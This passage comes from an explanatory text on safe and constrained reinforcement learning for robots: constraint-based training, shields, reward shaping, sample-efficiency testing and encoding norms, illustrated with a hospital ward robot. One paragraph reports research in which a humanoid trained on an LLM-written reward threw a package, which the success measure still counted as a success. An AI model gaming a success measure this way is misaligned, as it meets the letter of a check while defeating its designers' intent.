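The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The steepness of its slope, 1/(t · (d − J_C)), is the penalty per unit of additional cost. With t = 100 and a limit of 0.1, this penalty is 0.2 when the robot averages 0.05 entries, 1 at 0.09, and 10 at 0.099.

The robot therefore stops short of the limit. In the ward example, it gains 0.133 per entry, and the penalty for each further entry reaches that value at 0.025 entries per trip, a quarter of the limit. With t = 1,000 the robot would settle at 0.0925, close to the limit, and with t = 10 it would never use the bay. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on a simulated walking robot. With t = 10 it met its limits with wide margins but followed speed commands less well. With t = 1,000 its unwanted body motion ended at 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

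An untrained robot usually starts outside the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. Kim and colleagues solve this with a temporary limit slightly above the current cost:

temporary limit = max(d, current cost + α · d)

With α = 0.02, a ward robot that averages 0.3 entries gets a temporary limit of 0.302. Because the average is so close to this limit, the penalty weight is 5, which pushes the average down. Once the average reaches 0.2, the temporary limit drops to 0.202, and the limit keeps tightening this way until the real limit applies.

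### Seven walking robots

Kim and colleagues used this method to train walking policies for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas. The robots weigh between 11 and 135 kilograms. The reward has only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and eleven constraints cover the other requirements.

Six of the eleven constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or a part of the body other than the feet touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as how fast the feet slide during contact. Most are conditions on current measurements and need no temporal logic. The gait constraint also uses a clock for each leg to determine when that foot should be on the ground. This constraint serves the same purpose that a reward machine served for the A1 robot.

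Kim and colleagues set most of the limits on events at 2.5% of time steps, so a robot could scrape its body along the ground for 1.5 seconds per minute and still comply. The trained robots stayed well below this, with body contact in 0.2% to 0.8% of steps. After 1.6 billion simulated steps, all seven robots met all eleven limits.

Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked outdoors on slopes, stairs and loose ground without further training. Kim and colleagues checked three of the limits on about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo. Violations were 0.7% for joint angle, 0.1% for joint speed and 0.2% for torque, again below the 2.5% limit. The limits learned in simulation therefore held on the physical Raibo, at least for the quantities its sensors could measure.

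### Violations that cut off future reward

In *constraints as terminations* (*CaT*; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), a violation reduces the robot's reward at that step and at every later one. At each step, the method calculates a probability δ that the robot's rewards end there. The learner maximizes the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + …, with each reward also multiplied by (1 − δ) for its own step and every earlier one. The simulated robot keeps going after a violation, so it can learn how to recover.

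For each constraint, the program divides the size of the violation by the largest recent violation, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability p. The largest of these values is δ. Suppose the ward robot may drive at no more than 1 metre per second, p is 0.25, and the worst recent excess was 0.4 metres per second. At 1.2 metres per second, the excess is half that, so δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. One such step reduces the robot's reward from then on by an eighth, and five in a row reduce it by about half.

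The method needs rewards that are never negative. Camacho and colleagues' shaping scheme penalizes the ward robot by 0.081 for every step without progress, so ending future rewards after a violation would also end these penalties, and breaking the rule would increase its total reward. Adding a large enough constant to every reward avoids this.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p to 1 for dangerous events, such as hitting a knee on the ground, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the others. On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. After the same amount of training, a competing constrained method, which adds a penalty while a limit is broken, earned 593.2 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. When every constraint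 had p = 1, the robot learned nothing, which Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement hindering exploration. A version in which any violation, however small, ended all future reward also failed. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never received any reward to learn from.

The policies for rough terrain also ran on the real robot. The table shows how often the robot got past each obstacle, with each success rate based on 40 attempts, and how much of the time it exceeded the torque limit.

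| Version | Stairs | Stairs, sideways | Slope | High platform | Over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Commanded speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| As a reward, with style limits everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

One of the style limits keeps the robot's body level. The first two versions apply the style limits only on flat ground. The third applies them everywhere, which makes it hard for the robot to climb a platform as high as its own body, because it has to stay level. A limit that makes sense in most places can therefore ruin the task if it has no exception.

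In these tests, motion-capture cameras supplied the shape of the terrain. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, extended the method to a robot that uses its own depth camera. The robot climbed, leapt and crawled, and cleared obstacles 1.5 times its height. They report that constraints were easier to tune than penalties and crucial for a safe transfer to the real robot.

### Less tuning or less training?

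Kim and colleagues use a small example to show how constraints can reduce engineering work. A simulated robot rewarded only for speed and low torque scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and did not trot. Fixing these problems with extra rewards took nine rounds of training and adjustment. The engineer tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 for body contact, then did the same for sliding. The weight of 10,000 stopped the sliding but lowered the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer had to reduce the weight. Using constraints instead took three rounds, one for each problem. The final policy trained with constraints also scored slightly better on speed, at 0.92 compared with 0.87 for the one trained with extra rewards.

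This is a single example, and Kim and colleagues chose the steps in both searches. An engineer who started with a weight of 10,000 would have needed fewer rounds. But the reason for the difference is plausible, because an engineer can understand what a limit of 0.1 metres per second on sliding feet means before training starts, unlike a weight of 1,000.

They also tested whether the settings carry over to another robot, and found that the constraints made them easier to transfer. With a twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo, Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, followed commands poorly and held its legs in odd positions. With three rewards and the constraints, it walked about as well as Raibo did. The constraints did not improve speed tracking on Raibo itself, where the error was 0.498, compared with 0.359 for the twelve-term reward. The error fell to 0.367 when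 the constrained learner received the same type of speed reward.

None of this shows that a robot learns from fewer steps. If every round takes equally long, three rounds use a third of the simulated experience of nine, but each round still needs as much as before. The *CaT* experiments compare constrained methods only with one another, not with a learner that uses rewards and penalties alone. *SoloParkour* does save experience, but for a different reason. Its camera-based policy reuses recordings from an earlier policy that had exact information about the terrain. Without those recordings, the camera-based policy learned much less within the same computing budget.

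### How a shield calculates risk

A shield has to judge an action before the robot takes it. Manganaris and colleagues' constrained Q-learner does something similar with a safety estimate that it learns from experience, whereas a shield usually calculates the risk from a model in advance. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

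The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. V(s′) is the probability of ever breaking the rule from s′ if the robot acts as safely as possible. V is 1 in every state where the rule is already broken. A program finds the other values by repeatedly setting V(s) to the smallest risk among the actions in s, until the values stop changing.

Suppose the floor next to the closed bay is wet. If the robot drives east, it reaches a dry square with probability 0.9, and from there it can avoid the bay for certain. With probability 0.1, it slides to a square from which even the safest driving ends in the bay with probability 0.2. The risk of driving east is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the move, and one with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield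 allows only the least risky one.

Such a threshold applies to each action, so the risk of a whole trip can be much higher. V is calculated as if the robot will drive as safely as possible from the next step on, but the learner may take another small risk instead. If it takes a 2% risk of entering the bay on each of 20 moves, its chance of entering at least once is 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%, although each move is within the 5% threshold.

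Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this with a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the robot takes an action with a 0.02 risk of violating a rule. If no violation occurs, (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.031 remains. A second risk of 0.02 leaves 0.011, which is too little for a third. They prove that the total probability of a violation stays within the original budget if the model is right.

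### Removing an action

The simplest way to apply a shield is an action mask. Suppose the policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. The program sets that action's probability to 0 and divides the others by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, and the robot never tries the blocked one.

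Alternatively, the learner chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action, such as braking. This works with any learning algorithm, but the program must assign the reward to either the original choice or the replacement. Suppose the ward robot chooses to drive into the bay, the shield sends it north, and the robot later delivers the medicine. If the program records the reward under "drive into the bay", the robot learns that driving into the bay is a good choice.

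In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) found that the learner came to depend on being corrected by one of the shields they used for comparison, which credited the reward to the action the learner chose. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the car often drifted close to the edge of the road. In the video game FlappyBird, the same kind of shield blocked every unsafe action, but the learner never solved the game. The paper's own method credits the reward to the action that the shield carries out.

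### When shields speed up learning

A shield can shorten training because the learner wastes fewer attempts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this in six small gridworlds where the agent has incomplete information about its surroundings. The shield tracks all the states the agent could be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. It requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

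In one task, an agent had to find its way through a maze of traps. Moving at random without a shield, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 random steps. The shielded learner therefore found the reward sooner and more often, and learned much faster. Part of the benefit came from tracking which states the agent could be in. In some tasks, learners that received this set of possible states as an extra input improved even without a shield, though by less.

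In another task, the agent had to escape from a faster robot. The shield raised the success rate of random movement from 1% to only 8% and hardly improved learning. It seldom blocked an action, and most of the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. The ban on the curtained bay is similar.

Pranger and Könighofer obtained clear gains from shielding in two gridworlds, averaged over five runs. In the first, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside a lava field. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible move and allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the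 goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

Politowicz and colleagues wrote short lists of forbidden actions by hand instead of using a model. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, they blocked pushes away from the side the pole was falling toward once the pole had tilted more than 3 degrees. The shielded learner solved the task in 200 episodes, while the ordinary learner had not solved it after 500. In FlappyBird, the bird could not flap when above the gap between the pipes and had to flap when below it. This reduced training from 1,750 episodes to 1,550 and saved more than 20 hours.

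These lists deliberately ban useless actions as well as dangerous ones. For example, the rule "Don't push the cart away from the falling pole" is half of the solution to CartPole. The gains therefore show how much a good hint helps, and a rule that only protects someone may help much less. These experiments with shields were also all run in games or simulations, so they don't show how much time a shield would save a physical robot.

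### Taking the shield away

A robot that never tries a forbidden action does not learn to avoid it. On the ward, the Q-value for entering the bay would stay at its initial value. If that is higher than the value of the detour, the robot will drive into the bay as soon as someone removes the shield.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shielding in a two-player version of Snake, where each player collects apples and avoids collisions. In a first experiment, a simple learner with a shield won 96 of 100 games, and one without a shield won 54. The shield stayed active during these games, so the higher win rate could reflect better learning, the shield's protection during play, or both.

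In a later experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of a neural network and let each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Two of the versions also received a penalty for every action the shield blocked.

| Shield during training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
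| Permissive, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four versions did about equally well when they played with a shield, but without one, the version that had trained without a shield was clearly the best. The shields raised the reward during training largely by preventing mistakes that the learner would otherwise have learned from. Even the penalties did not fully replace that experience. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a robot trained with a shield should keep using it.

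Carr and colleagues had more success withdrawing the shield gradually. Over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, unshielded learners broke the safety rule 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. Learners with a permanent shield never broke it. When the shield disappeared abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the counts were 1,867 and 502. When the program applied it less and less often, they were 27 and 5. During the gradual withdrawal, the learner occasionally experienced the consequences of a forbidden action while already following a good policy. The ward robot would still need its shield, because even five violations would be unacceptable around patients, though they may be acceptable in a gridworld.

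### Too cautious, or too trusting

A strict shield can block actions that the task requires. In one of the Snake experiments, a shield that allowed up to a 1% collision risk gave slightly lower rewards during training than one that allowed up to 50%. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was even a small danger, and the opponent finished first. A strict shield on the ward would also keep the robot out of the bay when a patient has collapsed there, so absolute blocks work poorly for norms with exceptions.

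Limited foresight causes the opposite problem. Calculating the risk for every state in advance can take hours, so Könighofer and colleagues' shield calculates it during the game, and only for the next crossing. It could look up to 17 steps ahead in less than a second. But it does not account for dangers beyond that horizon, so the snake can enter a corridor from which every exit is risky. A ward robot could likewise calculate the risk while it drives down a corridor, provided it can wait at the end if the result is late.

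The model may also be wrong. In the lane-keeping task, Politowicz and colleagues tested a shield that simulated the car's next movements. The simulations found a safe way out even when the car was dangerously close to the edge, so the shield let unsafe actions through. The same thing happened in FlappyBird, where the learner with this shield improved faster than any other at first but ended with a lower score than the learner without a shield.

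Pranger and Könighofer's software avoids such mismatches for its own gridworlds because it generates the model from the simulated environment. Engineers can add a shield to an ordinary training program with a few lines of code. For any other environment, they have to write the model themselves. The software also stores every state separately, which restricts it to small worlds.

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, a program can estimate them from recorded moves. Suppose the ward robot drives past the bay ten times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the risk is 0, and a shield that relies on it will allow the move. But an exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of slipping extends to 31%. After 100 moves without a slip, the upper end is 3.6%, and after 1,000 it is 0.4%.

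Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built robust shields, which assume the worst probabilities within such intervals. They tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Agents with robust shields met that level whenever the program could build the shields. But with few samples, these shields restricted the agent so much that it earned less, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide to build a shield. With more samples, the rewards came close to those earned with a shield based on exact probabilities.

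A comparison of training times can easily leave out the time spent collecting samples. On a ward of 100 squares with four actions, taking 1,000 samples of each action in each square requires 400,000 moves before training begins. At one second per move, that is more than four and a half days of driving. Some of these moves would have to test what happens right next to the closed bay, so engineers would need a simulator or an empty ward.

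## Testing whether the rule made learning faster

A robot that trains with a rule may learn faster because of the rule, or because it had an extra sensor, better settings or a lucky run. A fair test has to rule out the other explanations. It also has to count the time spent writing the rule, building its detectors and collecting samples for a shield.

### Scoring every learner on the same task

Total reward is a poor way to compare learners that receive different rewards. Suppose the ward robot delivers the medicine in ten moves. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for delivery only, this trip earns 0.9^9 ≈ 0.39. With Camacho and colleagues' potentials, the same trip earns 0.9^10 − 0.81 ≈ −0.46. A better measure is the share of trips in which the robot delivers the medicine without entering a closed bay, along with the number of moves those trips take.

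The success reward has to match this measure. If the comparison robot receives 1 for every delivery, including those through the bay, it cannot learn about the ban, and the test favours the rule. It should receive 1 only for trips that satisfy the whole rule.

Sample efficiency is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a level fixed in advance, such as success on 90% of trips. The whole learning curve matters too. In Zhai and colleagues' Pacman game, the pellet rewards seem to make a large difference after 1,000 episodes but almost none after 2,500.

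The learners also need the same sensor information. If the rule's labelling function reads the scale in the tray, the comparison robot should get that reading too. A learner can also get extra information through its reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) includes a comparison with hand-designed dense rewards for robot arms. These reward the arm for moving its gripper to the object and the object to its goal, using information that the arm itself does not have. All these positions are available in a simulator, but a physical robot would need extra cameras or sensors to calculate the same reward.

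### Which comparison supports which claim

The full method gives the robot the rule's rewards and also tells it the current stage. If a robot using this method learns faster than another learner, how to interpret that result depends on which learner it was compared with.

| Comparison learner | What a lead for the full method shows |
|---|---|
| Reward for success only | The rule as a whole helps, though not which part |
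| Dense reward tuned by hand | The rule beats what an engineer might otherwise write |
| The rule's rewards without the stage | Knowing the stage helps |
| Reward for success only, with the stage | The rewards along the way help |

The block-stacking experiments covered all of these except the hand-tuned dense reward, and the gait experiments tested only the stage.

If a learner gets the rule's rewards but is not told the stage, the same move on the same square earns different rewards at different times, and the learner has no information that explains the difference. It may do worse than a learner with only a success reward, so beating it is weak evidence that the rule speeds up learning.

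Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends another test, in which the learner gets deliberately misleading guidance. On the ward, for example, the potential could lead the robot to the linen store instead of the cupboard. Any claim that a method tolerates a faulty rule requires such a test. Bahrpeyma also warns that benchmarks made sparse by removing a dense reward may still have a smooth structure that shaping can exploit, so the gains may not carry over to tasks whose rewards are naturally sparse.

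### Luck and tuning

If the methods with and without the rule are equally good and each gets three training runs, all three runs with the rule will still finish ahead of all three without it by chance in one comparison out of 20. With five runs each, this happens once in 252. Success rates from a few runs are also uncertain. If all five runs of a method succeed, an exact 95% confidence interval for its chance of success extends down to 48%. If 30 out of 30 succeed, it extends down to 88%.

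Unequal tuning makes this worse. If every setting had a 10% chance of producing a good run, an engineer who tried 20 settings for the learner with the rule would have an 88% chance of getting at least one good run, compared with 10% for a comparison learner given a single setting. The engineer should therefore try the same number of settings for both learners, then rerun the best ones with new random seeds.

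*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how adding a constant to the potential affects sample efficiency. Adding b to the potential of every state changes the bonus at each step by γb − b, which is −0.1 for γ = 0.9 and b = 1. This does not change how the potential ranks states, but it has the same effect as starting Q-learning with different Q-values, which can change how the robot explores. An engineer who tunes b for the learner with the rule should therefore also tune the starting Q-values of the comparison learner.

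### Robot time, computing time and engineers' time

In an invented example, a robot needs 100 hours of practice to learn a task. If an engineer first spends 20 hours writing a rule, the robot needs only 20 hours, so the rule saves 80 hours of practice. If an engineer's hour costs the same as a robot's, the rule cuts the total cost by 60%. If it costs more than four times as much, the rule costs more than it saves, although the robot may still be ready sooner.

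Now suppose a more elaborate rule needs new detectors and takes 200 hours to write, but saves 80 robot hours on every task that uses it. At equal prices it breaks even after 200/80 = 2.5 tasks, so it pays from the third task on. More generally, let W be the hours of writing, A the hours needed to adapt the rule to each task, S the robot hours saved per task, and c the price of an engineer's hour in robot hours. The rule pays once the number of tasks n satisfies

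n > cW / (S − cA)

With c = 4 and five hours of adaptation per task, n must exceed 800/60 = 13.3, so the rule must be used for at least 14 tasks to produce a net saving. If cA is as large as S, there is no net saving for any number of tasks.

A simulator that runs 4,096 robots at normal speed, the number used in the gait experiments, gets through 80 robot hours in about 70 seconds. Saving that time doesn't justify spending 20 hours on a rule. The rule may still be worth writing if the robot would otherwise never succeed, if the final behaviour is better, or if it saves the engineer rounds of reward tuning. But a good simulator takes engineering time too, and some tasks are hard to simulate.

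Savings in robot steps can also increase computing time, as with the replay of each move for every stage of a reward machine.

### When theory predicts a gain

Ng and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether shaping speeds up learning. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and colleagues proved that good guidance can reduce the experience needed to learn. Their learner starts with an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's value and a factor β, chosen so that the true value never exceeds β · Ṽ(s). It uses the estimates to decide how strongly to explore, and lowers any learned value that exceeds β · Ṽ(s).

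Suppose the ward robot is at a junction where the best action has a value of 0.6 and the estimate for the west corridor is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the corridor's true value is at most 0.3, so the best route cannot go that way. After a few visits the learner stops going west, and it never has to explore the rooms reachable only through that corridor. If β is 4, the corridor's true value is at most 0.8, so the estimate does not rule the corridor out.

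The main term in their bound on the reward lost during training grows with the square root of the number of states the rule leaves. The number of trips needed to bring this term down to a given average loss per trip is proportional to the number of states, so a rule that excludes half of a maze halves the number of trips.

In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, guidance helped a great deal when the learner started in the middle of a double corridor, because the learner could ignore the wrong half. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal.

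The result applies to a specially designed algorithm that does not simply add the estimates to the reward. Stage potentials cannot rule out corridors this way because they have the same value on every square within a stage.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give a simpler argument about the starting point. If a program has the map and calculates values by repeated updates, each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.9, reducing an error of 1 to 0.01 takes 44 rounds. If the potential is already within 0.1 of the true values, 22 rounds are enough. Fewer rounds mean less computation, but a good potential can also save robot steps, because Q-learning with a potential is equivalent to Q-learning that uses the potential as its initial values, provided both learn from the same experience.

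Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, is equivalent to subtracting a baseline from the estimated value of each action. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Many of these methods already learn a baseline from experience, so a potential should help mainly while it is more accurate than the learned baseline.

Better exploration can account for much of the gain that a test attributes to shaping. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives bounds on the samples needed for a task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. If both are 20, a learner with only the task reward needs at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 samples. A bonus for visiting new states reduces this to 20 × 42 = 840, and adding learned shaping rewards reduces it to at most 42.

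### When extra rewards did not help

In some experiments, dense rewards sped up training but led to worse final behaviour. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target. One version was penalised for its distance from the target and rewarded for being inside it. Another received −1 at every step until it stopped at the target. They trained each version 30 times with the same settings.

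The arm with the distance reward learned faster. After training, however, the arm with the constant penalty reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and stayed there longer. Vasan and colleagues also scored each policy on the other learners' rewards. On the hard version, the policy trained with the constant penalty scored better on the distance reward than the policy trained on that reward. But the setups differed in how episodes ended as well as in the reward. Episodes with the constant penalty ended when the arm stopped at the target, while those with the distance reward always lasted 1,000 steps.

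They then trained four physical robots, two arms and two wheeled robots, to reach targets using camera images and only the constant penalty. Each robot had five training runs, each taking 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience, not counting resets and charging. On the two arms, the final policies were only slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward.

These robots could learn without intermediate rewards because they often reached the target by accident. Vasan and colleagues checked for about ten accidental successes in the first 20,000 steps, which took 13 to 33 minutes. An engineer could run the same check before writing a rule. In the ten-move delivery with one correct route, 20,000 random moves amount to 2,000 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%.

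*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed. An agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation, and it trained faster with a dense reward than with a penalty per step and a reward at the end. It eventually performed just as well with either (five runs, with 95% intervals).

The right amount of feedback can change during training. *AtomicRL* (2026) studied long robot-arm tasks in simulation. With one of its two learning algorithms, rewards for completed subtasks led to higher success than denser shaping rewards for progress. According to the paper, dense rewards guide a robot that seldom succeeds, but later distract it from finishing the task. Its method therefore reduces the shaping rewards as training goes on.

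Rewards derived from a formal rule can also make learning worse. *RECREG* (2026) tested reward shaping with potentials calculated automatically from a reward machine, in a gridworld with safety rules. One learner became slightly less stable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while another settled on the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different form of shaping, adapted from a method for LTL rules, improved both learners.

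### Demonstrations, corrections and generated rewards

A person can often show a robot what to do without writing a rule. In the invented example, watching and correcting the robot throughout its 20 hours of practice would take as long as writing the rule. The supervisor would have to repeat this for each new task, whereas the engineer could reuse the rule. But corrections need no formula, and they can cover details that no detector picks up. Ankile and colleagues' simulated nut task shows how effective human guidance can be as an alternative to a rule.

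Language models can write the reward function instead. In Ma, Liang and colleagues' *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 received a task description and the simulator's source code and wrote 16 candidate reward functions per round. Reinforcement learning software trained a policy with each candidate that ran without errors, and GPT-4 then revised the best one using statistics from training. Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times, for up to 400 candidates per task.

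The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. All policies were scored on the same task measure and trained with settings that suited the human rewards, which if anything put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the search could try hundreds of candidate rewards per task, compared with one human reward. The experiment therefore shows that the search finds good rewards without establishing whether it reduces the experience needed for learning. The search is practical because the simulator can train policies up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods.

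A measure of task success can also miss part of the task. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, which counted as a success because it reached the target. Lee and colleagues' method also uses GPT-5 to check videos of each policy and revise the reward when the behaviour departs from the instructions. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies had a similar success rate to Eureka's but followed the instructions better, as judged from videos by another model, GPT-4.1.

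On the 12 tabletop tasks, each search ran five rounds of four candidates, with 50 million simulated steps per candidate, for a total of one billion steps. A single physical robot running at 25 steps per second would need more than a year to take that many steps.

A formal rule could forbid the throw directly. The formula G(moving → contact) requires the humanoid to touch the package whenever the package moves. A program can check this at every step if it has labels for movement and contact. "Gently" would also require a limit on force. The Eureka and RDA experiments did not include a learner with a formal rule, so they do not show which approach needs less work or training.

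Atasever and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a simulated walking robot. Handwritten rules beat reward code from GPT-5.5 at the highest speeds. The result covers only final performance, so it doesn't show how much work each reward took.

### Coding agents that build their own success tests

Coding agents now also run the whole process on physical robots. In Xiao, Xie and colleagues' *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent first writes one program that resets the scene and another that decides whether an attempt succeeded. People provide a few minutes of labelled successes and failures for the second program and specify how accurate and fast it must be. The agent then chooses and revises the training method, using reinforcement learning, imitation or ordinary control code.

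Xiao and colleagues tested this on two-armed robots, with tasks that included inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide and pushing a T-shaped block into position. The table shows approximate times to reach near-perfect performance. Robot hours are elapsed time multiplied by the number of robots, including idle time.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Robot hours with one | Robot hours with eight |
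|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | 40 minutes | over 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Pushing the block | 5 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 16 |

Eight robots finished the work sooner but used about three times as many robot hours. Language-model use also rose faster than the number of robots, and individual robots spent more time idle while agents read one another's results. These times exclude the initial building of the reset and success programs.

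Xiao and colleagues report that their robot reached 100% success at pin insertion faster than with a leading method that keeps a human in the loop, but their success measure allows up to eight attempts. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on half its attempts would score 99.6%. The researchers chose this measure because they also wanted to test recovery from mistakes. The results also depended on the agent. All three agents they tested solved the block task in simulation, but two failed to solve it on the real robot.

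Agents can also skip reinforcement learning. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an agent that revises a robot's control program after every trial. This takes much less computation than Eureka's repeated training runs, but according to the paper, peak performance is likely to be lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

ENPIRE's experiments did not include a formal rule either, but its success tests could make such rules easier to build. For one task, an agent wrote a program that uses two camera views to check whether a zip tie's strap has passed through its head, and returns a result in under 150 milliseconds. This program is a labelling function for a single fact. An agent might build a detector for "curtain closed" in the same way, using a few minutes of labelled recordings. That could remove much of the work required for the 200-hour rule in the invented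 example.

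## Encoding ethical and legal norms

So far, the ban on closed bays has been part of the ward robot's task, and a trip that breaks it has simply failed. A hospital would probably want a more detailed policy:

- The robot must stay out of any bay with a closed curtain.
- It may go in while an alarm is sounding.
- If it goes in without an alarm, it must leave at once, and it must report the entry before it reaches its patient's bed.

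The rules for entering the ward are norms, so a robot can break them, and what it does next still matters. An alarm makes an exception to the ban on entry, and a robot that enters wrongly takes on new duties to leave and report the entry. The automaton for the ward rule cannot represent these duties because every transition from its Violated stage leads back to Violated.

### Obligations, permissions and definitions

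Logicians call norms that govern behaviour *regulative*. They write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q is true". A prohibition of p is an obligation to keep p false, and a permission makes an exception to a prohibition. A *contrary-to-duty obligation*, such as the duty to leave the bay, arises only when someone breaks another obligation.

*Constitutive* norms are definitions of the form "X counts as Y". On the ward, having a front wheel past the curtain rail might count as being in the bay, and a nurse's emergency call might count as an alarm. Ethical and legal rules need many such definitions because they use words like "private" and "safe", and no sensor measures privacy or safety directly.

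### Why a single formula fails

Let a mean that an alarm is sounding and "out" that the robot's current action is to drive out of the bay. Write v for c ∧ ¬a, being in a closed bay without an alarm. The exception then causes no trouble, since the ban becomes G ¬v. The duty to leave is G(v → out), and an engineer might join the two:

G ¬v ∧ G(v → out)

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the second half of such a formula, the duty to leave if v becomes true, adds nothing to the first half, G ¬v. If v never becomes true, the duty never arises. If v does become true, the run violates the whole formula, whatever the robot does next. A robot that backs out immediately therefore gets the same verdict as one that stays beside the patient.

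An engineer could instead accept a breach as long as the robot fulfils the duty that follows from it. But then the ban usually has no effect, and only G(v → out) remains. The robot may cut through closed bays any number of times, provided that it keeps driving towards the way out. Philosophers know this problem from the "gentle murder" puzzle, in which one ought not to kill, and the duty to kill gently if one does kill is not meant to lift that ban.

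Neufeld and colleagues illustrate both failures with a small game. A merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and sells them at a market on the far side, and bandits attack it in two dangerous areas. It should avoid these areas but, if it is in one, negotiate by handing over its goods. The merchant cannot reach the market without entering a dangerous area, so the strict formula keeps it at home. Under the lenient formula, its best path leads through both areas, although it could have avoided one of them. (The researchers worked out these paths by hand, without training a learner.)

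They also prove that no LTL formula can express the obligation itself and be true of exactly the runs that comply with it. The negation of "p is obligatory" is a permission, and no run can break a permission. A run that complied with the obligation would therefore have to make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible. A formula can still describe which runs comply, but it allows only two verdicts. The ward example requires at least three: one for a robot that stays out, one for a robot that enters but makes amends, and one for a robot that enters without making amends.

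Many of these methods also have difficulty with actions, because they label only states. To ban cutting down a tree, Neufeld and colleagues had to describe the act as being at a tree and then at loose wood. Banning that sequence would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood already lay.

### Rewarding compliance

Several formulas, each with its own reward, can distinguish more than two outcomes. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) develops this approach. A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a list of temporal-logic formulas, each paired with a reward. A program turns every formula into an automaton. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus the reward for every formula satisfied by its run so far. As with a reward machine, the robot learns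 what to do for each combination of its own state and the automata's current stages.

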